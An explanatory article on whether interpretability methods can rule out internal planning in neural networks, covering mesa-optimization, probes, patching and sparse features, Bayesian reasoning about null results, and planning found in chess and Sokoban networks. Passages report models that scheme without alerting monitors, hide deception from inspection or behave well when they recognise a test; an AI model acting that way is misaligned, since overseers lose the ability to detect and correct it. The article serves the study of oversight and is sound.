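# Can interpretability show that a neural network does no internal planning?

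## What internal planning is and how researchers look for it

A neural network plans internally when it represents possible future states or actions and uses those representations to choose its present output. A chess network plans in this sense if its representation of future moves affects the move it picks now. A language model does so if its representation of a later word affects the word it is writing now. Any such planning is learned rather than programmed. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and researchers have to find out afterwards what procedure the network uses.

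Interpretability researchers study a network's internal mechanisms to find out whether it plans. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a practical standard for understanding a network's decision-making, which is that knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other goal such as controlling it. Researchers have found planning in several networks. Whether they can also show that a network does no planning is a separate question, and some arguments about AI safety depend on the answer.

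### Tools and agents

Those arguments divide AI systems into tools and agents. A tool maps inputs to outputs without having a goal or comparing possible futures, so it has no reason to deceive its users, resist shutdown or gather resources. An agent searches over possible futures for ones that serve its goal, and it may well find plans that involve deception or gathering resources, because these help with almost any goal. On this view, if researchers showed that nothing inside a network performs such a search, they would have shown that the network is a tool, and many worries would no longer apply to it.

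Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an influential early version of the distinction between tools and agents in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group working on AI risk. His example of a tool, excerpted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each one and displays the best. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the best action. Karnofsky's tool therefore does search, but it counts as a tool because it only displays the result and because its programmers can keep the calculating step separate from the acting step.

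Programmers have no such control over steps that a network learns for itself. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. They call a trained network that fits this definition a "mesa-optimizer". The definition depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the search was done by its designer and the cap runs none itself.

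The safety worry is about the objective. A network that searches needs some criterion for choosing among options, and training produces that criterion without anyone specifying it. Suppose an agent learns to solve mazes in which every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, so the developers may not learn which objective the agent acquired until they put it in a maze with blue doors. In the same paper, Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for coherent objectives, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. If it is not necessary, a network could pursue a dangerous objective without searching, and proof that it does no search would be less reassuring than the tool argument suggests.

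Hudson (2024) writes in *Searching for Searching for Search* that conclusively showing that a model does not search would be useful, since it would imply a limited ability to generalize, which could make deception less likely. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI", designed only to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. They rely mainly on the training process to keep goals out and expect less from interpretability, which they think may detect deception but does not certify that there is none. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also treats highly capable AI without agency as possible in theory, but notes the economic pressure towards autonomous systems.

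### One chess move, chosen three ways

People often use "search", "look-ahead" and "planning" interchangeably, but the differences affect what a researcher can claim to have ruled out. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle that illustrates these differences. White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

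One network might choose the knight move by matching a pattern. Knight sacrifices beside a hemmed-in king tended to win in its training games, so it scores them highly in similar positions. It does not represent the pawn's capture or the rook's arrival on h4. Such a network uses a heuristic, which is a rule that maps features of the present situation to an output without representing what comes later.

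A second network represents the capture and the rook move that follows, and its preference for the knight move depends on those representations. This network does look-ahead, which requires representing and using the future along at least one line of play. A third network does search. It also represents what would follow from other first moves, evaluates the resulting positions, and picks the knight move because it leads to the best position. Look-ahead and search are both internal planning, and every network that searches in this sense also looks ahead.

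All three play the same move, so this one position can't distinguish them. Varying the position helps up to a point. If a small change elsewhere on the board spoils the checkmate, a crude heuristic will still select the sacrifice, but a richer one may include the exception. Training can even compress the results of compute-heavy search into a direct mapping from situation to action, which is called amortized planning. Jenner and colleagues claimed that the network they studied looks ahead, but they did not test whether it searches. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that the network considers several lines.

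Researchers who study language models define planning in slightly different ways. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between the forward-looking and branch-aware aspects of planning, which is close to the distinction between look-ahead and search. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts planning with improvisation. When writing a rhyme, a model that improvises picks the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line, while a model that plans internally represents that word early on, and the representation influences every word leading up to it.

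Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the most exact version. A model that has read *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) plans if it has a representation of some token or concept *t* that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output *t* at position *n + k*, where *k* is greater than 1.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context in which *t* fits.

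Their simplest example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". If a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" where it would otherwise have written "a", both conditions hold. "The capital of Texas is Austin" probably doesn't meet the second condition, because a model can write "is" without representing which city comes next.

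A model can meet both conditions without comparing alternatives. If it writes "an" because it already represents the later word "accountant", it is planning by this definition, but it need not be an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. Conversely, a system that searches over possible outputs without representing anything later would be an optimizer that does no planning.

### Why "does it optimize?" is hard to answer

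The 2019 definition of an optimizer is hard to apply to an actual network. Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, argue that for most networks it is very hard to tell whether they meet it. Read broadly, the definition includes sparse linear regression, a routine statistical technique, and the attention mechanism in every transformer, since attention scans many inputs and reweights them. If optimization instead means something like a tree search that runs for as long as the problem requires, the definition very likely excludes transformers altogether.

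Hobbhahn and Peigné compare a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. Years of explicit calculation have shaped the grandmaster's instincts, but in that second the grandmaster is probably not calculating. They expect networks to work similarly, using a complicated stack of heuristics that borrows pieces from various search procedures. They also expect optimization to increase gradually from model to model, with no point at which it switches on. If they are right, the statement "this network contains no optimization" may be neither clearly true nor clearly false. They would rather ask whether a network is capable of long-term planning that could end in catastrophe.

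Hudson tried to define search broadly enough to cover every kind. His definition was roughly a process that generates options (actions, outcomes or intermediate points), repeatedly produces new sets of options from the old, and ends by choosing one action. He judged it useless because it was far too broad to guide anyone looking inside a network. A narrow definition, however, may leave out the way the network searches.

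Even the distinction between search and heuristics is not sharp. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski proposed dividing optimization into selection, which can generate and evaluate many options, and control, which acts without trying out alternatives. He gave examples but no formal definition. A thermostat is a standard example of control, yet one could also describe it as searching over two options, "up" and "down". In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out that a chess player can search over threats that any good plan must deal with, in which case someone looking for candidate moves would miss the search.

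Anyone who wants to certify that a network does not plan must therefore first specify whether they mean that it does no look-ahead or no search. "No look-ahead" is the stronger claim because it also rules out searching over possible futures. However, many harmless systems would fail that standard, including one that looks ahead only to choose between "a" and "an". "No search" is closer to what the tool argument needs, but it is harder to define.

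### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and so is the network in Leela Chess Zero, the chess engine that Jenner and colleagues studied. The full engine combines its network with a conventional search program, but the researchers examined the network alone.

A transformer treats its input as a set of positions. Each position holds a token in a language model, while in Leela each of the 64 squares is a position. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The network begins by turning each position into a list of numbers (768 in Leela), and a stack of layers then updates these lists one layer at a time. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. The list at a given position, which each layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream.

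Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for every pair of positions, which determines how much one draws on the other. The MLP processes each position separately. Leela has 15 layers with 24 heads each, or 360 heads in all.

This design limits what a transformer can do in one pass. Information moves only upward through the layers, as NicholasKees and janus stress, so there is a hard cap on the number of sequential steps. Each layer also runs only once per pass, so if a search needed the same evaluation routine five times in sequence, the network would have to learn it five times in different places. Recurrent networks are less limited because they reuse their layers. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one that runs three layers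 three times before each action and carries its internal state on to the next.

A language model can also get around the cap by writing out a plan, reading it back and continuing, because it makes one forward pass per token. A human or a monitoring program can look for this kind of planning in the text. Hanna and Ameisen worry about unwritten planning because a model could use it to scheme without alerting such monitors. Written planning matters for the tool argument because a model that never planned within a single pass could still plan over thousands of them.

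### Five tools

Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches. Researchers can propose a concept, such as "the square the rook will move to", and look for the part of the network that represents it, or they can break the network into parts and then ask what each part does. Researchers use probes in the first approach, sparse features in the second, and interventions in both.

A **probe** is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from activations. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum for each possible answer, $l_k = w_k^\top g$, where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ the learned weights for answer $k$, and picks the answer with the largest sum. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained probes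 to read the direction in which a box would next leave each square. They also trained probes on the raw board, to check that the first probes were not working out the answer themselves. A positive result shows that information about the future is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen observe that a probe could predict the future outputs of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that model does no planning. A null result shows that this probe could not read this quantity from these activations.

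**Activation patching** tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one detail, such as a chess position and a copy with one piece removed. They rerun the first input, replacing a single activation with its counterpart from the second. If the preferred move changes, that activation held information about the difference and the output depended on it. If the move stays the same, the network may still use the activation, since the relevant information may have been the same in both inputs. The choice of inputs therefore determines what the test can detect. Jenner and colleagues picked alterations that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected a weaker network's, hoping to isolate whatever Leela does beyond simple pattern-matching.

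**Ablation** is a cruder method, in which researchers remove a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average value, and see what gets worse. The component can be as large as a group of channels or as small as one attention weight between two squares. A drop in performance shows that the network relied on the component, but not what for. If performance doesn't drop, the network can perform as well without the component on those inputs, though the component may still have contributed when it was intact.

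In **steering**, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations during a run to push behaviour one way. If they add the direction for "push this box left" and the agent reroutes the box, the representation can drive behaviour, at least when it is artificially strengthened. If the agent doesn't change course, adding that direction at that strength in that layer was not enough to redirect it.

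A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for **sparse features** instead. They train an auxiliary model to re-express the activations as a much longer list in which most entries are zero and each remaining entry, ideally, stands for one concept. A sparse autoencoder does this for one set of activations. A transcoder, which Hanna and Ameisen used, takes the input $h$ of an MLP, computes the sparse list $z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, and predicts the MLP's output as $W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. People then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. An active "accountant" feature that feeds into the choice of "an" is a candidate plan with readable content, which researchers can then ablate or amplify. If they find no such feature, they can conclude only that no feature in this dictionary, as labeled, represented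 upcoming text.

Researchers usually combine several of these tools before claiming that a network plans. Bush and colleagues require that an agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They test these requirements by probing for concepts a planner would need, watching how the decoded plan changes while the agent computes, and changing the plan inside the network to see whether the agent follows the new one. They first have to guess which concepts to probe for. In Sokoban, they made a good guess that the agent would plan square by square, because what happens on a square depends only on its neighbours.

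## Why finding planning is easier than ruling it out

Bush and colleagues needed only one correct guess about how their Sokoban agent might plan, and they confirmed theirs by finding plans that affected the agent's moves. If their guess had been wrong, they would have learned only that the agent did not plan in that particular way.

### The two claims written out

Let $R(x, a, \ell, e)$ stand for the following statement: on input $x$, the network runs planning algorithm $a$ in the components $\ell$, represents future states or actions in the encoding $e$, and bases its output on the result. Using $\exists$ for "there is at least one", the claim "this network plans" is

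$$\exists x \in D\;\; \exists a \in P\;\; \exists \ell \in L\;\; \exists e \in E:\; R(x, a, \ell, e).$$

Here $D$ contains every input in scope, $P$ every algorithm that meets the chosen definition of planning, $L$ every set of components where such an algorithm could run, and $E$ every way in which activations could represent the future. In words, there is at least one input on which the network runs some planning algorithm, somewhere, in some encoding. Using $\forall$ for "for every", the claim "this network does not plan" is

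$$\forall x \in D\;\; \forall a \in P\;\; \forall \ell \in L\;\; \forall e \in E:\; \text{not } R(x, a, \ell, e).$$

Researchers can prove that a network plans by confirming one planning mechanism on one input. Ruling out planning requires showing that the network does not plan under any combination of input, algorithm, location and encoding, so a single unexamined combination leaves the question open.

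Proving the first claim still takes work, because $R$ requires that the output depend on the plan. The claim is also modest, since it holds even for a network that plans on one input in a thousand. But researchers can complete the proof and can tell when it is complete.

To prove the second claim, they have to cover four large sets:

- **Inputs.** A chess network might recognize most positions by pattern and look ahead only in the sharpest ones. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about $10^{47}$ different prompts of just ten tokens.
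- **Locations.** Leela's 360 attention heads form 64,620 pairs and about $10^{108}$ possible groups. Ablating the heads one at a time tests 360 of those groups.
- **Algorithms.** A network could work forwards from the present, backwards from a goal, or through the threats that any good move must answer. A test designed for one of these may miss the others.
- **Encodings.** Researchers have to assume something about how a network stores concepts before they can look for them. Sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that features are sparse and linear, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out.

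Ayonrinde and Jaburi also raise a harder problem with encodings. A network might rely on "alien concepts", which affect its output but can't be translated into human terms. If it planned with such concepts, a researcher could isolate the right activations and still not recognize a plan. Interpretability therefore depends on the conjecture that networks have few important alien concepts. They state this conjecture but leave the arguments for and against it to later work.

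A null result is also a "for every" claim, but about much smaller sets, such as one layer and one kind of probe. Extending it to all of $D$, $P$, $L$ and $E$ is difficult. Mathematicians can prove facts about every triangle without checking each one, because they reason from what all triangles have in common. A network's architecture allows some reasoning of this kind, since it rules out any algorithm that needs more sequential steps than a forward pass provides. But researchers have no comparable description of every way a large trained network could represent the future.

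### Best-case and worst-case transparency

Evan Hubinger, lead author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, built a research roadmap around this difference in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). Best-case transparency means understanding a chosen piece of a network, such as what a particular attention head does. It is called best-case because researchers may choose the pieces that are easiest to understand. Worst-case transparency means answering questions about the whole network, such as whether a given algorithm exists anywhere in it, so researchers can't leave any part out.

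"This network contains no search" is a worst-case claim. Hubinger describes a level of progress at which researchers could reliably tell whether a network contains algorithms such as optimization, and he thinks interpretability can eventually give the kind of insight that safety requires. He makes the task easier by requiring success only on networks that ordinary training would produce, not on every network someone could construct, and by excluding networks that are actively trying to evade inspection.

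That second exclusion is a problem, as Hubinger acknowledges, because developers who could check only non-deceptive networks would not know whether theirs was one. A deceptive network might also follow a simple strategy, such as rarely computing anything about deception, that would make the inputs on which researchers could catch it very rare.

Hubinger suggests getting round this by checking for a precursor of deception rather than for deception itself. Developers would make sure that the network plans only a short way ahead, in the hope that deception requires a longer horizon. This resembles the tool argument and has a similar weakness, because it works only if deception does need the longer horizon. Hubinger notes that a network with a short horizon might cooperate with future versions of itself and so act like one with a long horizon. Developers would also have to show that the network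 never plans more than a few steps ahead, which is itself a claim about every input, location, algorithm and encoding.

### How much a null result should change the estimate

A null result can be good evidence without being proof. Its strength depends on two properties of the method. The sensitivity $s$ is the probability that the method finds planning in a network that plans, so its miss rate is $1 - s$. The false-alarm rate $f$ is the probability that it reports planning in a network that does not plan. If $p$ is the probability of planning before the test, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a null result:

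$$P(\text{plans} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the network plans and the method misses it. The denominator adds the probability of the other kind of null result, where the network doesn't plan and the method correctly finds nothing.

Suppose that 100 of 200 networks plan, and that a method detects planning in 60% of the networks that plan and falsely reports it in 5% of those that don't. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of a real method. The method gives 135 null results, 40 from networks that plan and 95 from networks that don't, so a network with a null result still has about a 30% chance of planning. A positive result is much more informative. Of the 65 positive results, 60 come from networks that plan, so a network with a positive result has about a 92% chance of planning.

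If the sensitivity rises to 99%, the method misses one planner and again finds nothing in 95 of the networks that don't plan, so the probability of planning after a null result is 1 in 96, or about 1%. The null result is now stronger evidence than a positive one, because it divides the odds of planning by 95, while a positive result multiplies them by about 20. The logical asymmetry between the two claims remains at any sensitivity, but the asymmetry in evidence depends on the miss rate. The false-alarm rate matters much less. If it rose from 5% to 30% in the first example, the probability after a null result would rise only from 30% to 36%.

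Researchers can also combine weak methods. Suppose three methods each have 60% sensitivity, and one method's failure on a planner doesn't make the others more likely to fail on it. All three then miss $0.4^3$ of the planners, or 6.4%, and find nothing in $0.95^3$ of the other networks, or about 86%. After three null results, the probability that a network plans is about 7%. But if all three methods miss the same 40 planners and find nothing in the same 95 non-planners, the second and third tests add no information, and the probability stays at about 30%.

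The prior matters as well:

| Evidence (false-alarm rate 5%) | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One null, sensitivity 60% | 4% | 30% | 79% |
| Three nulls, sensitivity 60%, shared blind spot | 4% | 30% | 79% |
| Three nulls, sensitivity 60%, independent | 0.8% | 7% | 40% |
| One null, sensitivity 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

If someone is already fairly sure that a network plans, perhaps because it does so well at a task that seems to need planning, one weak null result should leave them fairly sure.

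Interpretability methods probably share more blind spots than their variety suggests. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both look for concepts as directions in activation space, so both might miss plans stored in another form. The people who choose the concepts and label the features also often have the same ideas about what a plan should look like. Even a small shared blind spot limits how far null results can lower the probability of planning. If every available method misses the same 10% of networks that plan, and the prior probability of planning is 50%, then no number of null results can bring it below about 9%.

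### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

Suppose a method finds planning with probability $s$ in networks that plan and probability $f$ in networks that don't. If $s$ is greater than $f$, a null result is less likely from a planner than from a non-planner, so it lowers the probability that the network plans. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which people often use to summarize the problem, is exactly right only when $s = f$, in which case the method can't tell planners from non-planners.

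How strongly a null result counts against planning depends on the method's sensitivity, which is the share of planning networks it would detect. Someone who looks around a small kitchen and sees no piano has excellent evidence that there isn't one, because pianos are hard to miss. A null result from a method that detects 99% of planning networks would be nearly as convincing. If the method misses most of them, a null result is weak evidence, just as failing to see an ant in the kitchen is weak evidence that there isn't one.

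The slogan makes more sense as a warning about methods whose sensitivity is unknown. Suppose researchers think a method is equally likely to have a sensitivity of 99% or 10%, so its average miss rate is 45.5%. One null result then lowers the probability that the network plans from 50% to about 32%. The probability stays that high because most of the misses would come from the 10% case. To get the 1% figure, researchers need good reason to believe that the method's sensitivity is high for networks like the one in question, and they can test this only on networks they already know to plan.

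### Nanda's argument about proving a negative

In May 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, wrote that researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis about a network. But he thought it would be extremely hard to show rigorously that a network has no circuit for deception, because researchers could always have missed one. The same reasoning applies to planning. Nanda asked whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a network to rule one out, and thought that high-stakes deployment called for far more certainty than current methods could provide. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thought that failing to show it would be little evidence that the model is aligned.

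In Bayesian terms, Nanda was saying that the miss rate is high or unknown, and he gave reasons for both. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, so they can leave out the features that matter. Nor do researchers have an independent record of what a network is really doing against which to check their explanations. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of messy heuristics and special cases alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Nanda guessed that important capabilities, deception included, would be in the clean part, but he was not sure. If he is right about that, a method could leave much of a network unexplained and still have a low miss rate for the things that people worry about. (Researchers disagree about whether one could get round the problem by running only the part of a model that they understand.)

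Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he came to recommend treating it as one layer of defence among several. For example, a probe that needs little compute might monitor a model all the time and, when it detects something, trigger a check that needs more, such as having a second model read the first one's written reasoning. He argued that interpretability would be worth having even if it were no more accurate than the other layers, provided that its errors were not correlated with theirs. Correlation between errors accounts for the difference between 7% and 30% in the example of three null results. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he also called for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence.

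He did not think behavioural testing avoids the problem, since a model may recognize a test and behave well during it. He was also cautious about his own forecast, saying he could not predict what large numbers of highly capable AI researchers might discover.

### The hope for worst-case guarantees

Nanda was responding to an essay published a month earlier by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei hoped for something like a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and he thought recent breakthroughs gave the field a real chance of producing one. Such a scan would have a miss rate close to zero. But in December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which researchers can measure their progress directly.

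Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. His team had trained unusually sparse models and could explain some of their behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. A 2022 explanation of a similarly complex behaviour had needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. Gao also admitted that every existing technique scored exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding his field could devise, and that full understanding might turn out to be impossible. One commenter objected that even a perfect answer to one question about a network would require an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it, which would make worst-case claims very hard to avoid.

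The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, takes a different approach. Its central rule, as an ARC researcher explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either in a whole network or in any of its components. His example is a function that equals +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. The task is to estimate the function's average over all numbers up to $2^{30}$ (about a billion).

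If someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and the values add up to 40, the usual estimate of the average is 40/1,000, or 0.04, which assumes that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. An estimator of the kind ARC wants starts from the presumption that the values average zero and are unrelated to one another. Under that presumption, the 1,000 checks provide information about only those 1,000 numbers, so the estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. If the presumption is false, this estimate could be badly wrong. ARC is betting that any such failure will have a reason that researchers can find and build into the estimator.

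The method would estimate how often a network behaves catastrophically, even if nobody had ever seen it do so. This would address the danger that makes people care about planning, though it would not show that the network does no planning. ARC doesn't expect to get such an estimate by inspecting finished weights alone. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs, and such inspection would fail on a network whose weights were scrambled this way. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

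The networks that researchers can fully explain are still tiny. ARC released *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as difficult test cases for understanding networks completely. Some of these networks only find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) describes networks with dozens to hundreds of parameters as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

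Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, estimates the approach's chances in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has an explanation of the kind ARC is looking for, but he gives less than even odds that finding these explanations will be tractable, meaning not much harder than training the network. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

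## Planning found inside game-playing networks

Leela's network (109 million parameters) and one of the Sokoban networks discussed below (1.29 million) are both far larger than the networks in ARC's test collection. Nobody can fully explain how either works, but researchers have found planning in both by guessing well about where to look and what to look for.

Games make it easier to guess how and where a network might represent a plan. Other programs can work out the best line of play, so researchers know which future moves a good planner should represent. The networks also keep a separate set of activations for each square of the board, which suggests where those moves might be stored. Jenner and colleagues also point out that people know how to write chess engines by hand, so they know what kind of reasoning to look for in a chess network.

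### Look-ahead in Leela

Jenner and colleagues examined only positions where they thought look-ahead was likely. They began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move and an annotated best line for both sides. They kept the puzzles that met three conditions, about 22,500 in all. A much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, had to give each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10%, which suggested that simple heuristics would not find them. Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one fairly obvious line to look for.

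Because of the second condition, the study could detect look-ahead only along lines the researchers had already identified. If Leela got a puzzle wrong, they had no reason to expect it to represent the correct line. It might have been looking ahead along another line, but they note that this would be difficult to demonstrate without knowing which one.

Leela scores each possible move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers store future moves in the same way, on the squares those moves involve. They count each side's turn as one move, so the "third move" is the starting player's second. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, the third move is the rook's move to h4. If the guess is right, the activations on h4 should matter when Leela chooses the knight move.

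They tested this with activation patching, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, which for a move with probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they excluded that square, the first move's landing square and the square they had altered, then took the largest reduction from any of the other 61 squares in each puzzle. Those reductions averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

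The important square also changed from layer to layer. In early layers it was the altered square, in middle layers the third move's landing square (h4), and in late layers the first move's landing square (g6). This suggested that part of the network was moving information from h4 to g6.

When Jenner and colleagues patched the 360 attention heads one at a time, a head in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect. For each puzzle, it computes 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from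 a later move to the one Leela has to choose now.

Jenner and colleagues also found signs of the opposite process. Dozens of heads attend along the lines on which a particular piece can move, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, for example, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. They blocked the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's landing square, except for the connection that represents the move itself. In puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move, this reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

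Finally, they trained a probe to read the third move from Leela's activations. They modelled it on the calculation by which L12H12 relates two squares:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right).$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the landing squares of the first and third moves, $h_y$ is the list of activations on square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The probe gives each square a score based on its activations and those on $t_1$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe picked the right square 92% of the time. Probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights did so 15% of the time, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself.

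The three kinds of evidence come from different methods, which strengthens the case, but all three rely on the same guess about landing squares. They show that Leela looks ahead along one line of play, in puzzles chosen because they seemed to require it. Jenner and colleagues did not test for search, and they caution that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

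Cruz applied the same methods to longer puzzles and found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, which is the player's fourth. The evidence weakens with distance, and probes identified the seventh move's landing square with low accuracy, though still better than on a random network. L12H12 appeared to carry information back from the fifth move's square as well as the third's, and it responded to the same arrangement of squares wherever it occurred in the line. This looks more like a reusable mechanism than a separate rule for each distance.

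Cruz also tested whether Leela represents more than one line, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves, one starting line A and the other line B. Leela gave each move a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of B's third move often increased the odds that Leela would choose A's first move, and the same held with A and B swapped. This should not happen if the network represents only its top line.

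Some of that effect would occur under almost any mechanism. Leela's move probabilities have to add up to one, so anything that weakens B's first move strengthens the alternatives. Damage to B's *third* move also weakens its first, which is more informative because it suggests that Leela represents the future along both lines. It is harder to say whether Leela compares those futures in any richer sense than scoring each first move and converting the scores to probabilities. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

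### Correct solutions that Leela discards

Jenner and colleagues excluded every puzzle that Leela got wrong. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines some of those puzzles with the logit lens. This method runs an intermediate layer's activations through the network's output stage to show which move the network would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move, but the network finally chose a different one.

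They called these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, using filters otherwise like those of Jenner and colleagues but also requiring that Leela find the rest of the winning line when given the first move. For comparison, 23,601 puzzles met the criteria for solved ones, so forgetting is not rare.

Look-ahead was working in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square was again unusually important in the middle layers. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, although probes on random networks also did worse on the forgotten ones. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again reduced the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. In one example, this reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The plan still affected Leela's output, but not enough to determine the move.

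Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failure to a learned preference for safe play. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The change happens late, since Leela still solved 63% of the puzzles just before the final MLP. A separate part of the network, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of cases. The training objective doesn't explain the failure either. Leela learns to imitate the results of a tree search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the winning move.

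To test their explanation, they steered the activations in layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the override, but the steering was not very specific. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it also let Leela solve about a third of those that no layer had previously solved, and it caused 129 new failures. Leela may therefore have solved some of the forgotten puzzles because the steering made its play more aggressive in general, which tends to work in puzzles.

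The result shows that Leela can look ahead and still miss a nearby checkmate, so such a miss is not enough to rule out planning. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, roughly half of them within two of the player's own moves. However, Sandmann and colleagues already knew the correct line from the puzzle database. It is still as hard as before to demonstrate look-ahead along a line that nobody has written down.

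### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The behaviour of recurrent agents trained on the game gave researchers a reason to look for planning. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) made one such agent wait six turns before its first move, and it solved an extra 4.7% of levels. The agent also often walked in circles at the start of a level, even though every step reduced its reward. When the researchers made it wait first, about three quarters of those early circles disappeared. It seems to have learned to walk in circles to gain time for computation, though its behaviour alone isn't enough to tell what it was computing.

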